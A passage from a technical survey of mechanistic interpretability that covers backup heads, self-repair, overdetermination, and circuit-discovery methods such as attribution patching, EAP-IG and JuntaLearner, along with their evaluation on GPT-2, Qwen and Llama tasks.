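which matches 3.68 apart from rounding. While the circuit is intact, patching the other heads costs 1.44. After a knockout of the circuit, the same step raises the logit difference by 1.08, because these heads now push the model towards the wrong name. Whether they help or harm depends on what the circuit is doing.

### Three patterns of interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured each head's interaction with the rest of the model. They found three patterns, which mostly follow the established groups. The table gives clear examples, in units of logit difference.

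| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 9, head 9** | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| **Layer 9, head 6** | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| **Layer 5, head 5** | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| **Layer 8, head 6** | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| **Layer 10, head 7** | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

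The name movers show backup compensation. They contribute a lot when the rest of the model lacks the clean input, but much less when the rest of the model has it. Head 6 in layer 9 has the second-largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but its noising effect is negative, meaning that noising it improves performance. The four backups that resemble name movers follow the same pattern, ranking between 4th and 12th by denoising effect but between 15th and 128th by noising effect.

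The previous-token, duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads are context-specific. They have small denoising effects and positive interactions, because their output is useful only if later heads have the right names to select from. The negative name movers are harmful, but less harmful in a clean run.

An interaction measures how a head relates to the rest of the model as a whole, so it can't identify which other heads are involved. A negative interaction therefore doesn't show that a head duplicates the name movers' work. A head that duplicates their work should matter more after the name movers are knocked out. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers show almost no change, with cross-interactions with the name-mover group no larger than 0.02. By contrast, head 2 in layer 10 has an interaction of only −0.07, yet its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 after the knockout.

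Cross-interactions are more specific. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head have negative values, as expected of heads in series. The largest, −0.503, is between the induction head and the S-inhibition head in the table above. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tests all 1,024 subsets of ten heads and similarly finds the strongest synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads. It also lists three heads that have almost no effect when patched alone but are important in pairs. One of them, head 11 in layer 4, has the seventh-largest noising effect in the data of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, so a head with almost no measured effect in one set-up may have a large effect in another.

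A positive cross-interaction doesn't always mean redundancy. The cross-interaction is positive for every pair of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover, because patching the S-inhibition head makes the negative name mover less harmful. For example, patching head 6 in layer 8 shrinks the noising effect of head 7 in layer 10 from −1.25 to −0.62.

Some MLPs in GPT-2 small are partly redundant in the task where the model has to complete a year with a later one. Earlier research described the first few MLPs mainly as a chain, which would make their cross-interactions negative. Most are negative, but MLPs 1 and 2 are an exception. Replacing MLP 1 alone lowers the logit difference by 0.374, replacing MLP 2 alone lowers it by 0.517, and replacing both lowers it by 1.107. The joint effect is 0.216 more than the sum, so each MLP matters more when the other is missing.

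### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers have long known that removing a cause may not change the outcome. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Removing just one throw would not have saved the bottle, so by a simple counterfactual test, neither throw caused it to break.

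*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes overdetermination as a case where causes are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. In preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle instead. Formal theories can still identify Suzy's throw as the cause by keeping some variables at their actual values when they test what happens without it. If Billy's rock still hits nothing, as in the actual event, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw.

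For two components, overdetermination and preemption look the same under noising. The separate effects are zero and the cross-interaction is +1. An experimenter has to look at the clean run to tell the two cases apart, because both components contribute to the output under overdetermination but only one does under preemption.

Mueller argues that searches over single components systematically miss causes. Suppose that two neurons both excite a third, whose response levels off. Either neuron alone brings the third close to its maximum, so removing one makes little difference, and a search that keeps only components whose effects exceed a threshold would discard both. Models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case these omissions would make the resulting picture of the model biased as well as incomplete.

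Mueller considers preemption easier to deal with, because simple ablation finds the active cause, and removing that cause exposes the backup. However, this works only if the backup doesn't fully replace the cause's effect. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) gives a small example in which one unit makes another fire, and a third would make it fire if the first did not. Switching off the first unit doesn't change the outcome, so the test misses both the cause and the backup.

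The recommended ways to avoid missing redundant components are to vary the data, search over sets of components, and combine noising with denoising. Denoising finds redundant components because restoring either one is enough to bring back the behaviour. However, Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each remains detectable. For example, MLPs 1 and 2 in GPT-2 small overlap only partly, and each has a clear effect of its own.

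### Self-repair

Backup heads are a case of preemption, and they are not unique to GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured how much each layer's output adds directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced that output with values from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

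For most prompts and layers, replacing a layer's output lowered the logit of the preferred answer by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lost whatever they took from that output. Replacing the output of attention layer 18, for instance, made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. Some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the preferred answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

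A toy model from the same paper shows how a component can contribute to the output without having any effect overall. Let the component output $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and let the final output be $y = x + f(x, u)$. The function $f$ can cancel the effect of setting $x$ to zero in two ways:

- **Self-repair:** $f$ is zero while $x = u$ but equals $u$ when an experimenter sets $x$ to zero. The output is $u$ in both cases.
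- **Erasure:** $f = -x$, so later components remove whatever $x$ contributes. The output is zero in both cases.

A component can have a noising effect of zero whether it performs all of the computation behind the output or its computation never affects the output.

Mueller gives an example with the same structure, also from Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Similarly, layer 20 may depend on layer 18, and the output on layer 20, while the output barely depends on layer 18. Researchers who follow influences link by link will include components with no overall effect. If they test only effects on the output, they will miss components that shape intermediate results. In Pythia 70M, for instance, a published circuit contained a feature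 that continues number sequences but nothing that fed into it. When Mueller used that feature's activation as the outcome, the analysis found earlier features that detect numbers and lists of numbers.

The origin of self-repair is unclear. Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though its developers did not use dropout. McGrath and colleagues instead conjecture that training occasionally breaks components and so favors robust networks, but they have not tested this.

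*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers can counteract each other without any intervention. It compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, layers in roughly the first two thirds of the network tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions is about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern, so results from GPT-2 may be a poor guide to the models that do.

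Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by changing the size of the earlier layer's contribution. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it could make the next layer add output in the same direction as the missing contribution, which resembles self-repair. They caution that such extreme changes create states that don't occur in normal use, and that the response to removal may have a separate cause.

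Corrections of this kind produce cross-interactions between neighbouring layers. Suppose one layer adds 1 to the logit difference and the next subtracts 0.4 times whatever the first added. Patching the first layer lowers the logit difference by 0.6, because the correction disappears too. Patching the second raises it by 0.4, and patching both lowers it by 0.6. If reductions count as positive effects, the separate effects sum to 0.2 and the joint effect is 0.6, so the cross-interaction is +0.4. An experimenter who ranked layers by their separate effects would classify the second as harmful, although it only corrects the first.

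### Interactions as information

One response to these problems is to measure denoising effects, which contain no interactions. However, this misses most of the heads that detect a repeated name. Measuring noising effects finds those heads but ranks one of the three name movers 142nd out of 144.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions instead of trying to remove them. If a component's interaction is small, its noising and denoising effects agree, and conclusions about it don't depend on which one the researcher chose. A large interaction indicates that the component's importance depends on the state of the rest of the model, and so perhaps on the prompt. Researchers can use the interaction's sign to decide what to test next. A strongly negative value, for example, is a reason to patch the component together with others that might do the same job.

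The evidence for this approach comes mostly from one circuit whose heads were already labeled. Researchers had assigned those labels by knocking out whole groups of heads, guided by hypotheses about what each group does. Without the labels, it would be hard to know that a positive interaction means one thing for an induction head and another for a negative name mover. In a model where the same heads serve several functions, the interactions would mix several relationships. The averages also hide a lot of variation across prompts, since the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the absolute value of its mean for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads.

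Measuring interactions can narrow the search over groups but doesn't remove the need for it. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, few enough to test them all, but 487,344 sets of three.

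## Methods for finding the group that carries a behaviour

Researchers can test every pair of heads in GPT-2 small, but most circuits are much larger. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, and there are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 heads out of 144. A model with $n$ components has $2^n$ possible groups of them. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, so there are even more groups of connections to search.

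The usual shortcut is to score components one at a time and select those with the highest scores. This takes only $n$ patched runs per pair of prompts, but the highest-scoring components may not form the best set. Two redundant heads can both score zero, while two heads in series are each scored for the whole of the same effect. Some newer methods therefore score or learn whole sets. Others still score components separately but compute the scores faster, because even $n$ runs per pair is slow for a large model.

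Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Arthur Conmy and others published in 2023, was an early attempt to automate the search. It treats the model as a graph of heads and MLPs, measures the importance of each connection by activation patching, and prunes those that matter little. Each measurement requires another run of the model, so researchers soon looked for estimates that needed fewer runs.

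### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2023. It estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient, which measures how quickly the outcome changes when an activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the size of the actual change gives

$$Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \approx \big(M(a) - M(a')\big)^\top \nabla_M Y(a).$$

The left side is the noising effect of $M$. One backward pass, the calculation used to compute gradients during training, gives $\nabla_M Y$ for every activation in the model. The method therefore needs only one run on each input and one backward pass, however many components there are.

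Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this formula to connections and called this edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP recovered the known connections better than ACDC on two of three tasks for which researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand. However, its estimates were not very accurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects.

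Attribution patching is inaccurate when the outcome is a nonlinear function of the activation. Suppose the outcome is the square of an activation that equals 3 on the clean input and 1 on the counterfactual input. The true noising effect is $9 - 1 = 8$. The gradient at 3 is 6, so attribution patching estimates $6 \times (3 - 1) = 12$.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured such errors for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest exact effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of the exact effects, depending on the combination. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 11 in layer 4 by a factor of 4.4. The head ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who kept the top 26 heads by attribution patching would miss it.

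Most of the error comes from the second-order term that the formula leaves out, $\tfrac12\,\delta_M^\top H\,\delta_M$, where $\delta_M$ is the change in the activation and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the outcome. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature arises mainly in the layers after the patched component, so a correction based on the component's own nonlinearity doesn't work. Computing the term properly takes an extra backward pass for each component, which loses much of the formula's speed advantage. They therefore use the term to flag unreliable estimates and correct only those. On the IOI task in GPT-2, this achieved 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the computation.

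The correction works much better on some tasks than on others. In Llama-3.1-8B, applying it in five small steps reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5% on the IOI task, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual recall.

Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to measure a few components exactly and use their errors to adjust the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors on a single prompt mostly have the same sign. They measured a sample of neurons in Gemma-2-9B exactly and shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error. This reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly. For average effects over many prompts of a factual task, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error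 by 75% to 79%.

Even a perfect correction would recover only the exact noising effect of each individual component. That effect would still include the component's interaction with the rest of the model, and it would not measure cross-interactions. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

### Averaging gradients between the two inputs

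Attribution patching can also miss an important component. Suppose the outcome rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then levels off. If the activation is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input, patching in the counterfactual value lowers the outcome by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this by computing gradients at several points between the two inputs. Their method is called EAP-IG, where IG stands for "integrated gradients", an older technique for measuring the importance of input words. It mixes the token embeddings of the two inputs in different proportions, runs the model on each mixture and averages the gradients. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated noising effect is

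$$(z_u - z_u')^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v Y\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right).$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the clean and counterfactual inputs, $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on those inputs, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$.

Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$. In the example above, if the activation changes in proportion to the embeddings, the five mixtures give it the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. This is still too low, but much better than zero, and more steps would bring it closer to 1. With five steps, EAP-IG needs about five times as much computation as EAP, and the amount still doesn't depend on the number of connections.

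Unlike EAP, EAP-IG can also use KL divergence from the clean run as the outcome. EAP takes its gradients in the clean run, where this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. The difference was largest for naming categories and for subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits did not work at all until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP had given too low a score to the essential connection between the embeddings and the first MLP. But on the IOI task, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching soon exceeded 0.8.

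EAP-IG was better than EAP mainly at identifying the few dozen most important connections, which largely determine whether a small circuit works. Its estimates were not consistently closer to the exact effects than EAP's.

Finding the group is harder when a researcher wants to explain the answer to a single question instead of an average over many. In *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026), EAP-IG's circuits for astronomy questions did better than random ones only when they included at least about 26% of the 386,713 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Using more integration steps did not help. Wu and Barez attribute the failure to noisy gradients and to scoring each connection separately, which ignores combined effects. When they generated many candidate circuits for each question and kept the best, circuits with 1.3% of the connections recovered, on average, about 60% of the model's performance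 on a question. Small circuits therefore existed that separate scoring had not found. However, choosing the best of many candidates may favour circuits that reproduce one answer by luck.

### Learning nested sets

Another method is to train a mask that selects which components keep their clean computation and which take counterfactual values, instead of scoring components and then assembling a set. Earlier versions needed a separate training run for each circuit size and a penalty to keep the circuit small. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns one ranking for all sizes, so each circuit contains every smaller one.

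The model's weights stay fixed, and each component $i$ has a trainable score $s_i$ that starts at zero. Every training step draws a random size $k$ and gives each component a weight

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $c_k$ is the number that makes the weights add up to $k$. For example, if four components have scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and $k$ is 2, then $c_k = 0$ and the weights are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. Each component then outputs a mixture, with a share $\alpha_i$ of what it computes in the current run and a share $1 - \alpha_i$ of its counterfactual value. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference.

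After training, the $k$ components with the highest scores form the circuit of size $k$. Because the method patches many components at once, the scores can reflect how components work together. A head that is useless without another head can still get a high score if the other head is usually in the circuit too. But the training objective only measures how well the circuit preserves the behaviour when everything else is patched. If two heads are redundant, keeping one is enough, so adding its backup does little to improve the objective.

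### Searching for backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups directly. The researcher first supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers in the IOI circuit. For every other head $u$, the method measures the effect of removing $u$ from the intact model and again after removing $S$. The head's score is the growth in the effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = E\big(z_{S} - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - E\big(z_{\emptyset} - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

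Here $z$ is the model's full logit vector after removing the components in the subscript, and $E$ measures the size of a change in the logits, with more weight on likely tokens.

A perfectly dormant backup has no effect while the primary set is intact. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a single component's behaviour in the intact model can always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant head. The growth in a head's effect avoids this problem because, before $E$ reduces it to a single number, it equals the sum of all the cross-interactions that link the head to one or more members of $S$. With three name movers, each head has seven such terms, and the method gets their sum from two runs per head.

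For the IOI task, Gong and colleagues calculated the probability that a randomly chosen backup name mover ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 by guessing. Their method reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score taken from the intact model and 0.767 for the best score taken only after removing the name movers. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 0.40. The method was therefore detecting a response to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

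They also tested whether the eight highest-scoring heads compensate for the missing name movers. After removing the name movers, they froze these eight heads at their outputs from the intact model so that the heads could not respond to the removal. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for freezing eight random heads.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across four groups of heads, the scores correlated positively with measured self-repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires knowing the primary set in advance.

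### Pinning witnesses

Self-repair can also hide the primary components. Formal theories of causation deal with the same problem in the Suzy and Billy example by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock hits nothing.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this idea to activation patching. They patch a set $M$ and hold some later components, called witnesses, at their clean values so that they can't compensate. For a set of witnesses $W$, the noising effect becomes

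$$Y(a) - Y\big(a, M(a'), W(a)\big).$$

A researcher rarely knows which components to pin, so the method averages the effect over many choices. In the IOI circuit, this reverses the order of the name movers and their backups:

| Group | Noising effect without pinning | Noising effect averaged over pinned witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Name movers** | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| **Backup name movers** | 0.74 | 0.60 |

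Pinning stops the backups from taking over, so the effect of the name movers becomes about eight times as large.

Pinning blocks self-repair, but it can also block the path through which a component normally affects the output. For example, if an induction head affects the output only through an S-inhibition head, pinning the S-inhibition head hides the induction head's effect.

### JuntaLearner

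Averaging over many sets and witnesses for each component would take too long in a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore developed JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. The steps are:

1. Give every candidate component an inclusion score of zero.
2. Draw several sets of size $k$. For each set, add random noise to all the inclusion scores and take the $k$ highest.
3. For each set, choose witnesses at random from the later components. The researcher decides whether to pin none, half or all of those available.
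4. Run the model on clean prompts with the set patched and the witnesses pinned, and measure the noising effect.
5. Use gradients to adjust the inclusion scores so that sets with large effects become more likely.
6. Repeat until the leading candidates stop changing or the steps for this size run out, then reduce $k$ and continue.
7. Rank the candidates by the gradients recorded during the whole run.

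Each candidate is either in the set or out of it, so the selection has no useful gradient, and step 5 uses the gradient of a smoothed version instead. The ranking in step 7 doesn't use the final inclusion scores, because the training algorithm rescales each candidate's updates, which loses information about the size of that candidate's effect.

For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the standard run starts with sets of 142 heads and then uses sets of 71, 43, 21 and 7. A large set is likely to contain both a component and its backup, so their joint effect can be detected. Smaller sets then help separate the components that matter from those drawn with them by chance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding one odd ball among twelve by weighing groups of decreasing size.

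### Judging a set

Measuring how many components a circuit shares with a known one can be a misleading way to judge it. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuit for naming a thing's category with its circuit for naming a capital's country. The two had a node overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. The comparison can also mislead because the known circuit may be incomplete.

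Interventions provide more direct tests. As before, let $Y(S)$ be the outcome when the model runs on the clean input with the components in $S$ patched. Let $C$ be the set of all candidate components and $S$ the proposed circuit. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{Y(C \setminus S) - Y(C)}{Y(\emptyset) - Y(C)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{Y(\emptyset) - Y(S)}{Y(\emptyset) - Y(C)}.$$

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is patched. Necessity, which *Slaying the Hydra* calls "kill", is the share that disappears when the circuit is patched. The faithfulness of a circuit therefore equals 1 minus the necessity of everything outside it.

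The 26-head IOI circuit has a necessity of 1.29, but its faithfulness, calculated from the figures in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, is only $1 - 1.44/3.68 \approx 0.61$. This means the circuit by itself preserves about three fifths of the behaviour.

High necessity may simply mean that the circuit contains components that the model needs for everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore apply the same patch to other tasks and subtract the average damage:

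$$\text{net} = \min(1, \text{necessity}) - \text{average over other tasks of } \max(0, \text{necessity}).$$

If removing a circuit destroys 90% of the behaviour under study and an average of 50% of other behaviours, the circuit's net score is 0.4. Improvements on other tasks count as zero, so they can't offset damage elsewhere.

All these measures depend on the size of the circuit, and a ranking gives a circuit of every size. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and others released in 2025, handles this by testing faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the components to all of them. It covers 12 combinations of model and task, including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and summarises the results in two ways:

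- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better.

If a circuit recovers more than the whole behaviour, the excess improves its CPR score and worsens its CMD score. This can happen when the circuit leaves out heads that push towards the wrong answer. Both measures also give large circuits most of the weight. Sizes between half and all of the components account for half of the area, while sizes up to 10% account for a tenth. Arora and colleagues point out that even a random ranking scores about 0.25 on CPR in the upper half, because the circuit eventually includes every component.

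In September 2026, their method led the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that exactly matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. Scores this far above 1 mean that the circuits give the right answer a much larger logit advantage than the model does. The training encourages this because it maximises the logit difference instead of matching it to the model's.

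The circuit recognition score (CRS) from *Slaying the Hydra* caps each result at 1 and averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. The choice of score can change which ranking of components does better. For subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking recovers the behaviour with very small circuits, while another has no effect until it includes about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The second ranking scores higher on CPR (1.01 against 0.94), but the first scores higher on CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

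### Results on fifteen model-task pairs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings of attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and remembering which box contains which object. The table gives CRS values averaged over the fifteen model-task pairs and the lowest net score for any pair.

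| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **JuntaLearner, tuned for each pair** | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| **JuntaLearner, one setting per model** | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| **Exact patching of single heads, signed** | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| **EAP, signed** | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| **Exact patching of single heads, absolute** | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
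| **Matryoshka Attribution** | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| **EAP-IG, signed** | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The most striking result is that exact patching of single heads nearly matches JuntaLearner with one setting per model. JuntaLearner is only 0.01 ahead on necessity and net, and level on faithfulness. The tuned version does better, but its score is inflated because the best of 24 to 76 settings is chosen separately for each pair and measure. Interactions between heads can make single-head scores misleading, as the name movers show, but on average this made single-head patching only slightly worse across these tasks.

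Signed rankings start with the heads that help the behaviour most, while absolute rankings also place heads that harm it near the top. Switching from absolute to signed scores raised the necessity of exact patching from 0.56 to 0.64, a much larger gain than switching from signed scores to JuntaLearner produced.

EAP-IG did worse than plain EAP at ranking heads here, although it had produced more faithful circuits in the earlier GPT-2 experiments, which ranked connections. In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG chose many of the same heads for different tasks. Patching these heads usually destroyed the behaviour under study, but it also harmed performance on the other tasks, and the net score was negative on three of the five tasks.

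JuntaLearner's clearest advantage over exact patching is speed on large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, it trained in 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching of every head took 97 minutes. The time for exact patching grows with the number of heads, whereas JuntaLearner uses a fixed number of training steps. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

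Pinning witnesses was less useful than the IOI example suggests. Pinning all available witnesses lowered the net score, necessity and faithfulness in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B it raised the net score but lowered the other two. The standard settings for all three models pin no witnesses. Testing sets of components may already provide much of the benefit of pinning, because patching a component together with its backup also prevents self-repair. Starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better results on all three scores in every model than testing single heads throughout.

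### Sets that suffice and sets whose removal stops the behaviour

The learned methods rank differently on different measures partly because they train for different goals. Matryoshka Attribution patches everything outside the circuit, which is how researchers measure faithfulness. JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself, which is how they measure necessity. Two heads, $A$ and $B$, are enough to show how far apart these goals can be:

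| How the behaviour depends on the heads | Proposed circuit | Faithfulness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Either head suffices** | $A$ | 1 | 0 |
| **Both heads are needed** | $A$ | 0 | 1 |
| **Either arrangement** | $A$ and $B$ | 1 | 1 |

In each arrangement, $A$ alone passes one test and fails the other. The circuit containing both heads passes both tests, but a method that prefers small circuits and uses only the test $A$ passes would select $A$ alone.

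The results on the fifteen pairs fit this pattern. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner beat Matryoshka Attribution on necessity in 12 pairs and on net score in 13, but did worse on faithfulness in 8. On MIB's 12 pairs, JuntaLearner again did better on necessity and net score. Matryoshka Attribution had higher faithfulness by both CPR and CRS, so overshoot alone does not explain its lead on those measures. JuntaLearner did much better on CMD, which penalises overshoot.

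Faithfulness is therefore the relevant measure for finding which components can produce a behaviour. Switching the behaviour off requires a group of components with high necessity whose removal does little damage to other tasks. Removing a circuit chosen for its faithfulness may leave backup components active.

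## Results on grammar, arithmetic and multi-step reasoning

Researchers tested several of the search methods above on subject-verb agreement and addition. The first mediation studies of these behaviours patched one neuron, one MLP or one attention block at a time. Later studies patched larger groups and used multi-step tasks, such as working out which month comes six months after August.

### Subject-verb agreement

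An English verb has to agree with its subject in number, even when another noun stands between them. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) studied this agreement in five GPT-2 models, Transformer-XL and XLNet. The clean input was the start of a sentence, such as "The mother behind the cars", and the counterfactual input changed only the number of the subject, as in "The mothers behind the cars". They used six sentence structures, with 300 prompts for each.

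The outcome $Y$ was the probability of the verb form that is wrong for the clean input divided by the probability of the right form, for example "approve" over "approves". As in the work on gender bias, effects are relative changes in this ratio, so the total effect is $Y(a')/Y(a) - 1$. If a model prefers the right form by 50 to 1 for both subjects, the ratio rises from 1/50 to 50, a total effect of 2,499. Measured total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed its subject. They were higher with an adverb in between, and lower with a prepositional phrase or a relative clause. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects.

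Finlayson and colleagues then measured the noising effect of each neuron separately and averaged the top 5% in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, these averages rose up to the top layers when subject and verb were adjacent. When even one adverb separated them, the averages peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. They concluded that these two models have two agreement mechanisms. In XLNet, the averages followed the second pattern for all the structures, which they took as evidence of a single mechanism.

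The difference between the curves may have a simpler explanation. The zero effect in the top layers suggests that the experiments patched neurons at the subject, as Vig and colleagues had done at the profession word. If the verb comes next, the model predicts it from the subject's position, so every layer there can matter. If another word comes between them, the model predicts the verb from a later position, and attention can't pick up what the top layer adds at the subject. XLNet always predicts a word from a separate position. The curves would therefore differ in this way even if each model had only one mechanism.

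Comparing which neurons are involved gives better evidence about what different structures share. Finlayson and colleagues compared the top 5% of neurons for each structure and found more overlap between grammatically similar structures. In GPT-2 medium, the overlaps matched the predicted similarities best in layer 21 of 24, though they reported the best-matching layer for each model. XLNet had less overlap than the other models, which is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism.

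### Other grammatical rules

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 grammatical phenomena and seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, the experimenters selected the 1% of residual-stream units whose activation differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They set the whole group to zero and checked how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The average drop varied by model, from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in a Gemma model.

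The groups for subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("these books") and pronoun agreement ("herself") shared about 15% to 23% of their units with one another, compared with 6% to 8% with groups for other phenomena and 1% expected by chance. So the sharing that Finlayson and colleagues saw between sentence structures extends, more weakly, to different kinds of agreement. However, Kryvosheieva and colleagues chose units by their response to errors, and a unit can respond to an error without helping the model avoid it.

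Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent pattern for attention heads, but Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found one for sentences in which a word like "who" stands for a missing object. "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there, while "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object such as "her". Kumon and Yanaka patched heads, MLPs and the residual stream between such pairs and measured the change in the log-odds of the two continuations.

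Kumon and Yanaka found that in Pythia 1B, a model with 16 layers, the same few heads carried the information to the last word in all seven constructions they tested. The main ones were two heads in layer 7 and one in layer 9. For the words "any" and "ever", which need a context such as a negation or a question, the important components varied across eight constructions, perhaps because these words depend on meaning as well as grammar. A control with capitals and countries, "Paris is the capital of" against "Rome is the capital of", showed a different pattern from the "who" sentences.

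The analysis was repeated with distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to swap. This method's results fluctuated when the test sentences used new vocabulary, whereas activation patching gave consistent results.

### Where a model computes a sum

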